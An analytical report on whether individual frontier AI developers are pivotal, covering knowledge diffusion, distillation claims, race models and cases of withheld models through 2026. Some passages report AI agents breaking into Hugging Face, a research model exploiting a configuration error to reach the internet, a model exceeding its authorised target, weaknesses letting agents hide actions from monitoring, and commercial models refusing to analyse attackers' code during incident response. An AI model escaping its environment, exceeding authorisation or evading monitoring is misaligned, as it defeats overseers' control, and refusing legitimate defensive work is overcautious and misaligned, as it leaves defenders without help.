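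A one-year noncompete clause lasts longer than most estimates of how far followers trail the leaders, so much of what a person knows about a particular model may be out of date when they start their new job. Their judgement about which experiments are worth running will probably stay useful for longer. British courts can enforce a noncompete clause if they consider it reasonable, but California, where most American developers are based, does not enforce them at all. Trade-secret law still forbids employees there to take confidential files, but engineers who leave will remember which approaches failed.

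Restricting publication may also encourage researchers to leave. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, notes that departures from DeepMind coincided with its stricter publication rules, and former staff told Nolan that they had joined to do research but ended up building products. They also mentioned low morale and the money offered elsewhere, particularly shares in companies about to go public. Publication policy was probably one reason among several, and no one has measured how much it mattered.

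### Claims about distillation

A competitor can also learn from a model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, and in February 2026 it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the practice was continuing. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models, in violation of its terms. It attributed about 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

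Anthropic competes with all three and supports tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it benefits if people believe that Chinese progress depends on American models. Outsiders also can't check its logs. In the same post, it calls distillation legitimate, since developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. It objects to competitors distilling Claude without permission.

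Several Chinese developers deny relying on distillation. DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately train V3 on answers from OpenAI's models, but that statement doesn't cover Anthropic's later accusation. V3 could also have benefited from OpenAI's answers anyway, because a model can learn from another model's answers even if nobody chose them for that purpose.

If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of V3's pretraining text. That is too little to replace pretraining but a lot for post-training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in the main supervised stage of R1. It allegedly had 150,000 exchanges, less than a fifth of that number, while MiniMax allegedly had 13 million, about 16 times that number. If Anthropic's figures are right, they are much stronger evidence of dependence for MiniMax than for DeepSeek.

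The value of each training example also matters. DeepSeek compared two ways of training a small model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Reinforcement learning alone raised its score on the AIME mathematics contest to 47.0 per cent. Training it on R1's answers instead raised the score to 72.6 per cent and took less compute. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the best existing models would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

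The gain from training on another model's outputs also depends on how much those outputs reveal. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Early Llama-based models trained to imitate ChatGPT gained little factual accuracy from its answers. Later developers may have gained more because they had stronger base models and could collect better answers. Outsiders would need the developers' own training records to tell how much longer any particular Chinese model would have taken without American models' outputs.

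### Published methods from China

Chinese developers have become a major source of published methods. China's share of the world's 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, according to the United Nations University. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of many leading models, along with reports that describe their design and training in much more detail than OpenAI does for its closed models.

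One widely used example is multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek described in 2024. As a transformer writes, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory to avoid calculating them again. With 128 attention operations side by side, each using keys and values of 128 numbers, every layer of V3 would have to store

2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token.

DeepSeek's method stores a compressed vector of 512 numbers, from which the network can recover the keys and values, plus 64 numbers that mark the position. The total of 576 is about 1/57 of the original amount, so the model can handle longer texts or more users at once on the same chips.

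Moonshot used the design in Kimi K2, and France's Mistral used it in Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025. Mistral Large 3's architecture closely follows DeepSeek V3's. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 with a modified form of GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning algorithm. Methods also pass from American researchers to Chinese developers. Keller Jordan, an American researcher who later joined OpenAI, described an optimiser called Muon in a 2024 blog post. Moonshot worked out how to use it in much larger training runs and published the result.

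Western companies have built products on the models themselves. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. In March 2026, the programming company Cursor acknowledged that its Composer 2 model had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a fact it had not mentioned at launch. Cursor said that only about a quarter of the compute used to train the finished model had gone into Kimi, and the rest into Cursor's own training.

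These cases show that Chinese open-weight models can take over Llama's former role. They are weaker evidence that the leading closed developers depend on Chinese research, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely disclose what they use. The only part of gpt-oss that came mainly from a Chinese company was its position encoding, which dates from 2021. OpenAI may have adopted DeepSeek's more recent methods in its closed models, or developed similar ones earlier without publishing them.

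Chinese developers also withhold some information. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of 16 notable open releases included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Other developers can therefore copy a network's structure and much of its training method, but they have to find or make their own data.

### Whether followers now take longer to catch up

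The lag of open-weight models has not clearly grown since the leading developers began to publish less. After DeepMind's rules on publishing became known in 2025, the average lag on Epoch AI's index rose from about three months to four, but the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of the lag in hacking skills fell. Using the length of tasks that models can complete, Mozilla estimates the lag at about 4.4 months and finds that open models are improving faster than closed ones.

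Secrecy may still have an effect. Followers now have more chips and stronger base models than they did in 2020, and they can hire from the leaders or train on the answers of the leaders' models. These advantages may have offset a delay that less publication would otherwise have caused. The effect may also be too recent to measure, because methods that DeepMind published before 2025 are still in use.

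The three new sources of knowledge also depend on leading developers to different degrees. Distillation requires another developer's model, and a recruit from DeepMind brings experience that DeepMind paid for. Developers can use published Chinese methods without either. However, the companies behind those methods could stop publishing for the same commercial reasons as OpenAI and Google, and Alibaba already keeps its Max models closed.

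## Models and arguments about whether one developer matters

Followers that learn from a leader's papers, staff and outputs would advance more slowly without that leader. Whether this makes the leader pivotal depends on the outcome in question. A developer could affect:

- whether a capability arrives at all
- when it arrives
- who reaches it first, and with what safeguards
- what other developers treat as normal practice

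So many organisations now use similar training methods that general-purpose language models would probably exist without any one of them. It is less clear how much a single developer affects their timing. Cottier's central estimate was that another developer would have taken about six months longer to produce a model like GPT-3. Developers with equally capable models can also choose different safeguards, such as which requests the models refuse and whether to release the weights.

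A developer's influence on normal practice is the hardest kind to measure. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy on the safeguards its models would need as they became more dangerous. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic had hoped that others would follow, and said in 2026 that this had happened only in part, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The order of events is consistent with Anthropic having influenced the other two, but the British government was also asking developers for such policies in the autumn of 2023, so they might have appeared anyway.

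### How much one developer changes the date

Suppose that *n* developers work on a capability independently and that each reaches it at a constant rate of λ per year. With λ = 0.5, a developer working alone would need two years on average. Independent rates add, so someone succeeds at the rate *n*λ, and the expected wait for the first success is 1/(*n*λ). Removing one developer lengthens that wait by

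1/((*n* − 1)λ) − 1/(*n*λ) = 1/(*n*(*n* − 1)λ)

| Developers (λ = 0.5) | Expected wait | Wait with one fewer | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| 5 | 4.8 months | 6 months | 5 weeks |
| 10 | 2.4 months | 2.7 months | 8 days |

The five-week figure is an average over two possibilities. The missing developer has a four-in-five chance of not having been first anyway, in which case the date doesn't change. In the remaining one-in-five chance, the expected delay is six months.

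The number of developers is a poor guide to how much one matters if they differ in strength. If one developer has a rate of 1.5 and four others have 0.25 each, the total is still 2.5 and the expected wait is still 4.8 months. But removing the strongest developer raises the wait to 12 months, a delay of more than seven months instead of five weeks.

The formula also assumes that the developers succeed or fail independently. A shortage at TSMC would delay all the leading American developers at once, so having five of them protects less against delay than the table suggests. The developers also learn from one another, which affects the calculation even more.

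### When followers depend on the leader

If a follower four months behind the leader would advance at only half its present speed without the leader's methods and outputs, it would need eight months to reach the leader's current level. A benchmark comparison would show the four-month lag, which is half the delay that the leader's absence would cause.

That calculation removes the leader only at the end, so it can underestimate the delay. Suppose the leader took 20 months to build the capability and the follower took 24. If the leader had never existed and the follower had worked at half speed throughout, the follower would have needed 48 months, and the capability would have arrived 28 months later than it did. The calculation can also overestimate the delay, because a leader that disappears frees chips, staff and customers, and a follower that picks them up may speed up.

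Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, put this dependence into an equation. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, was studying two rival countries, but the same reasoning applies to companies. In its simplest form,

follower's speed = *a* + δ*G*

where *a* is the follower's own research, *G* is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader halts when the gap is *G*₀, the follower catches up after

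(1/δ) × ln(1 + δ*G*₀/*a*)

months. Diffusion is strongest at first and fades as the follower runs out of things to learn. A halted leader therefore stays ahead for longer than its measured lead.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that fit this pattern. The group estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its rival, but that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Under Gan's formula, a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up imply that the follower gets about 80 per cent of its progress from diffusion. The share would be 94 per cent with a four-month lead and 58 per cent with an eight-month lead.

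In the six-month case, the follower is six months behind a leader that keeps going and would take twelve months to catch one that halts. If it learned nothing from the leader, it would need about 30 months to reach the same point, because its own research supplies about a fifth of its speed.

These numbers come from a scenario, and nobody has measured the share due to diffusion. In a fuller version of the model, where research speeds up as compute grows, Gan keeps the six-month lag but lets the follower rely entirely on its own work. The follower then takes 6.0 months to catch up with a halted leader, or 4.4 months if it also has as much compute as the leader. A measured six-month lag is therefore compatible with very different delays.

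A leader can also slow down without being overtaken, as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In Gan's main scenario, this takes less than 1 per cent of the leader's compute, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. The lead still shrinks, however, which leaves less time to respond. Even if both countries pause and the gap stays fixed, a follower that secretly broke the pause would catch up faster the later it did so, because stocks of chips would have grown. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause but 5.7 months two years later.

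Gan also calculates the risk of a catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI system. When both countries race, the risk is 80 per cent. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the risk falls to 29 per cent, so in this scenario a single leader can greatly change the outcome. A monthly limit on risk, however, raises the global risk to 97 per cent, even though it lowers the danger from the leader's own models from 75 to 65 per cent. This happens because the limit slows the leader late in the race, and the follower's less careful programme catches up.

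These results depend on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes the most advanced system in the model. Gan finds that the risk under a two-year pause by both countries is 7 per cent with that assumption and 79 per cent without it. The starting figure of 75 per cent for the leader's own risk is also an input, taken from the AI Futures Project. The model is more useful for showing how restraint could help or backfire than for predicting the size of the effect.

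### Who has to wait when a developer withholds a model

A developer may be easy to replace for a government agency and much harder to replace for a hospital. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models this difference. A developer must decide whether to release an existing model that could help both attackers and defenders. People without access look for a substitute. They might build their own model, steal the weights, distil the developer's answers, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a rival's release.

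The rates for each route add, as they did for independent developers. If distillation alone would take two years on average and a rival's release would take four, the combined rate is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 a year, and the expected wait is 16 months. Closing one route may therefore achieve little while others stay open.

Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, such as the many maintainers of open-source software. At a rate of λ, the probability of still having no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*).

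| Group | Rate per year | Expected wait | Still without a substitute after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 13 months | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 17 months | 50% |
| Opportunists with no other route | 0 | Indefinite | 100% |

With these rates, withholding the model delays defenders longer than it delays the attackers it is meant to stop. Commey proves that this happens exactly when attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do. Releasing the model could still be the wrong choice, because release would also help opportunists, who have no substitute for it, and nobody can recall published weights.

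A compromise is to give selected defenders the model before the public. This works only if they finish installing their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and attackers find substitutes at rate λ, the probability of success in a window of τ years is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

A one-year window succeeds about 70 per cent of the time in the baseline, where μ is 2.5. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast attackers (λ = 4), it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and a longer window hardly helps.

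Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with default safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of them, early access for defenders in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent and minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. These percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. The share for controlled access varied between 8 and 32 per cent when the ranges of the assumptions were narrowed or widened.

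In July 2026, safeguards on commercial AI models delayed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while it was investigating a break-in to its systems. The commercial models refused to analyse the attackers' code, so staff switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines, and finished the work.

In the model, a substitute is either adequate or useless, and each group finds one independently. Commey also warns that the lag between release dates is not the time a particular group needs to get a working substitute. That time is unknown for both attackers and defenders, so outsiders can't say which group a real decision to withhold would delay most.

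### How a race affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between AI developers that choose their own level of safety. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

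Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*. But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and it now runs an extra risk of ε in those. Teams stop cutting when the two effects balance:

*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

If this value exceeds 1, the teams take full precautions. The other two cases, in which teams know their own capability or everyone's, need longer calculations. With μ = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster.

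| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the danger in every row, and reducing enmity lowers it. Teams are safest when they know least, because a team that knows it is weak or closely followed has more reason to cut corners. But adding teams can lower the danger when capability matters much more than risk-taking. With μ = 5, *e* = 0.5 and teams that know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams cut corners and they rarely beat four others.

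In this model, a developer can be pivotal for safety without changing when advanced AI arrives, because its presence alone makes the others less careful. The model does not include timelines or the diffusion of research, and it assumes that the first success determines the whole outcome. It also assumes that every team has the same motives, which excludes a developer that values safety for its own sake.

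Adding a careful developer to the model by hand shows how rarely it would win. With five teams that do not know any team's capability, including their own, and with μ and *e* both equal to 1, the usual level of safety is 0.2. A team that took full precautions while the other four stayed at 0.2 would win about one race in 16,000. A careful developer would therefore need a large lead, or some influence over its rivals, to improve the result.

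### The argument that someone else will build it anyway

Developers often defend their work by saying that others would do it if they stopped. The full argument is that other developers will soon reach the same capabilities, so a developer that stopped would delay them very little and would give up its influence over safeguards, research and regulation. The conclusion is that a developer that cares about safety should stay near the frontier.

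This argument requires that a developer's absence would hardly change the timing of AI development but would make the safeguards or the rules noticeably worse. Evidence that rivals are close behind supports only the first condition.

Anthropic makes a version of this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls wondering whether to work on AI at all. He came to believe that the risk depended on the choices of those who build and govern AI, rather than being a fixed probability like a roll of dice. He argues that with many organisations able to build AI, how they do so "matters enormously". His examples are how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect it, and whether they are willing to hold it back.

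Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the more careful ones would no longer be in a position to study safety. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. The previous version had committed the company to keep its own models' risks acceptable whatever its competitors did.

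For the new condition on pausing to apply, Anthropic must have, or be about to have, a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. It must also have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

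Anthropic also promises to delay if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. If a single competitor introduces a better safeguard at a comparable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The lead condition commits Anthropic to pause only when it is likely to be pivotal. This is consistent with its argument, but the condition will rarely be met if the leading developers stay as close together as they were in 2025 and 2026. The policy doesn't say how many months make a lead significant, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether the condition applies. It can't see its rivals' unreleased models. If Gan is right about diffusion, Anthropic could also pause for longer than its measured lead suggests before a rival caught up.

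An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives another reason for easing the rules. Reaching a danger threshold under the old rules could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the company has largely given up hard barriers to release and now relies on its own judgement of benefits and risks, though he prefers an open retreat to a silent one.

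The condition is a minimum, since Anthropic added in April 2026 that it might pause in other circumstances too. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says it would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models that November, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But competitors and the public can rely much less on a promise to consider pausing than on a promise to pause.

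### Whether the belief fulfils itself

Developers may race because each expects the others to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that its advocates overestimate what the winner would gain. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural support for this. Participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. However, people playing a simple game are only a rough guide to how companies with investors and long contracts behave.

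People who doubt that one developer matters usually argue that a rival would race whatever anyone else did. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company can slow only itself, so one that pauses could lose years of work without making the world safer. It adds that investors have already committed enormous sums expecting fast progress.

Which side is right depends partly on the payoffs. Gan's example gives each country these values.

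| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

In both columns, a country does better by advancing, so it would race whatever it expected its rival to do, even if it were sure that the rival would pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gets 1.0 although each would get 2.5 if both paused. Only monitoring or enforcement can change the result.

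The 3.2 assumes a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe when one country advances alone. Using Gan's formula for that payoff,

(1 − risk) × 5 − 0.8

the value falls below 2.5 once the risk exceeds 34 per cent. A country confident that its rival would pause would then prefer to pause as well, and would race only if it expected the rival to. In that situation the belief really would fulfil itself, and a credible show of restraint could end the race. Much of the dispute therefore comes down to how dangerous each side thinks it would be to win.

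### Whether entrants speed up the race

A developer that enters the field to make AI safer also adds a competitor. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three developers approaching very advanced AI. If they race, they get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the risk is 4 per cent. Adding developers strengthens each one's incentive to race and raises the total risk in the cases the paper calculates.

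Those who favour entry can answer that one more competitor makes little difference in a crowded field. In the arrival-time formula with λ = 0.5, a sixth developer brings the expected date forward by only three and a half weeks. The effect may be smaller still if the new developer hires staff and rents chips that its rivals would otherwise have used, and it might develop safety methods that others adopt. This argument was weaker in 2021, when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, because far fewer developers were training large models.

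The arrival-time formula also leaves out how an entrant affects the effort of other developers, which is the main point of the objection. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, better safety practice offsets only part of the risk from greater speed. Requiring every developer to devote a quarter of its compute to safety lowers the risk from 75 to 54 per cent, still far above the 4 per cent under a common rule. This result depends on the model's parameters, which make racing developers devote half their compute to research.

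Publication changes the incentives in that model. If every developer shared its findings immediately, each one's research would advance all of them, so each would bear the full danger its research adds. No developer could then gain a lead by taking a risk that falls mostly on others.

### Whether being replaceable removes responsibility

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed this problem in 1973, using the example of George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. If only consequences matter, George should accept and work slowly. Williams thought this reasoning left out an important point, that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, as distinct from what others do when they refuse.

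Someone who cares only about outcomes can reply that George's refusal protects nobody and may make the weapons worse. By the same reasoning, a careful AI developer should not try to avoid complicity by leaving the work to a careless one.

But replaceability is a weaker excuse than it seems when every developer uses it, even judged by outcomes. In the five-developer example, one developer's withdrawal would delay the capability by only about five weeks. If four withdrew, the expected wait would rise from 4.8 months to 24, a delay of more than 19 months and about four times the sum of their separate effects. Developers can therefore create a large avoidable risk together by continuing, even if each is right that its own withdrawal would make little difference.

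George's case also assumes that he knows who would replace him. A developer that stops doesn't know whether its customers, staff and chips would go to a more careless rival or a more careful one. To use the argument honestly, the developer has to show that its safeguards are better than its likely replacement's, not merely that a replacement exists.

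## What happened when a developer held back

Several times since 2019, developers have withheld finished models or interrupted training. Their rivals sometimes filled the gap and sometimes followed their example.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and published a paper on it, but released only the smallest of the four versions, with 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November, nearly nine months after the announcement. The AI community had been talking about it all year, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary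 AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had published a full-size copy. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to release his version but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. On 22 August, two graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a copy with 1.5 billion parameters, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. This was 189 days after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and 75 days before it released its own full-size model. Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September, and Google released one with 11 billion parameters in October.

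When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, it acknowledged that larger models were already available and that motivated people could replicate a language model without its weights. It said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

The replicators had OpenAI's paper to work from, so their speed shows only that a developer gains little time by withholding weights after publishing the method.

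Some developers copied OpenAI's caution. Hugging Face chose not to release the large GPT-2 model behind its conversation program. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the large versions of Grover, a similar model. The startup AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, noting that this matched what others had made public. But the practice did not become a general rule, since Google released all sizes of its model at once.

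OpenAI's tests suggest that the last stage of the delay gave people very little protection. In those tests, researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next size and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by November, although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. The staged release may have prevented misuse, or GPT-2 may not have been useful enough to attract it.

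A staged release also fails if the weights leak early. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Google's chatbot before ChatGPT

Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, 18 months before ChatGPT appeared. Staff could use it, and from August 2022 small groups of outsiders could try it in a few narrow demonstrations, but Google did not offer the public a general chatbot.

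Google's managers told staff in December 2022 that a chatbot's invented answers would hurt Google more than a startup, because users trusted Google's search results. Popular Science's *Is ChatGPT groundbreaking?* adds that Google and Meta were more exposed to regulators, government investigations and bad press. Meta's BlenderBot had made racist remarks and repeated fake news within days of its launch that year. Google also had a commercial reason for caution, since it earned most of its money from advertisements, many of them beside search results that a chatbot might replace.

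Some of Google's competition came from its own former staff. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who had worked on LaMDA, left in 2021 after failing to persuade Google to release a chatbot. Their startup, Character.AI, opened its service to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. Anthropic had an early version of Claude working in the summer of 2022 but held it back, and later said it did so partly to avoid speeding up a race.

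ChatGPT's success ended Google's restraint within weeks. Popular Science, citing the New York Times, reported that Google declared a "code red", asked its founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin for advice on AI strategy, and planned more than 20 AI products for the following year. Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on a smaller version of LaMDA, 68 days after ChatGPT's release and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain after 111 days.

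Google could hardly have moved so fast without a working model, so much of its earlier delay was a choice. At least two companies had held back chatbots, and OpenAI's release was enough to change Google's plans. OpenAI was probably pivotal to when the rush began, but Character.AI's launch suggests that chatbots would have reached a wide public fairly soon anyway. Google had withheld LaMDA as a product but continued its research and development throughout.

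### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. It said the model could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. It gave access to roughly 50 organisations that make or maintain such software, so they could fix the flaws first. Anthropic was also short of computing power at the time, which may have made a small launch more attractive.

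Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps on AISI's simulated company network. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, and it completed all the steps in 2 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

OpenAI must have done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before Anthropic announced Mythos, so it can't have been copying the finished model. GPT-5.5 is therefore stronger evidence that a second developer would have reached the capability anyway than the copies of GPT-2 are. But the gap between Mythos and GPT-5.5 may have been longer than 16 days. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk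 of a several-month model lead". OpenAI may also have had GPT-5.5 for some time before releasing it.

Among open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close in July, about three and a half months after the Mythos announcement, completing one attack in ten attempts. In October, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates. Each attack cost about $1,000. This is easier than finding unknown flaws, Anthropic's main worry about Mythos, because a published fix reveals where the flaw is.

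Commey's formula for a defender's head start gives a rough idea of what the restriction achieved. At his illustrative baseline rates, a defender has about a 10 per cent chance of installing its protection both within 16 days and before attackers find a substitute. The chance rises to about a third over the 63 days until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June. GPT-5.5 came with safeguards against misuse for hacking, so its release did not immediately give every attacker what Anthropic had withheld.

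OpenAI showed similar restraint. A week after the Mythos announcement, it offered vetted security specialists GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model with fewer restrictions on hacking tasks. It had started the access programme in February, so it was not simply following Anthropic. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that in September the company judged GPT-6 Astra able to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. It released a version that refused advanced hacking tasks and planned to give vetted specialists fuller access, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian news report. Anthropic now sells Fable and Mythos on the same principle, restricting one set of skills while selling the rest.

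### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed down twice after agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. For two weeks in August, it stopped reinforcement learning on models meant for release. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

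During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Rivals therefore had no public confirmation for three weeks that the pause was over. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research also reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in October, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

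In late September, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the previous model, had reported results from a related test designed after the Hugging Face attack. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra.

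Products kept coming throughout.

| 2026 | Slowed or withheld | Released |
|---|---|---|
| August to early September | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra |
| Late September | OpenAI: training of its most capable models; GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol; Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5 |
| October | | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model; general release of some newer models | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2; OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra |

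Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* suggested that Astra might be OpenAI's last major release for a while. But OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, during its own pause, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same day. A week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which its list of launches, *Release*, describes as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price. Google also kept competing, with Gemini 4 Carbon.

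These releases don't show that rivals filled a gap OpenAI had left. A company needs weeks or months to prepare a trained model for sale, so Anthropic must have finished most of the work on Opus 5.5 before the September pause began. The effect of an 11-day interruption would appear in models released later and would be hard to separate from ordinary delays.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI answered each other

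Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called this a rare moment of agreement on a critical question, but noted that other forces were still pushing for speed. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

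On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company wanted to better protect the weights against theft and improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He also put their lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, or 12 to 23 per cent of a lead of 6 to 12 months.

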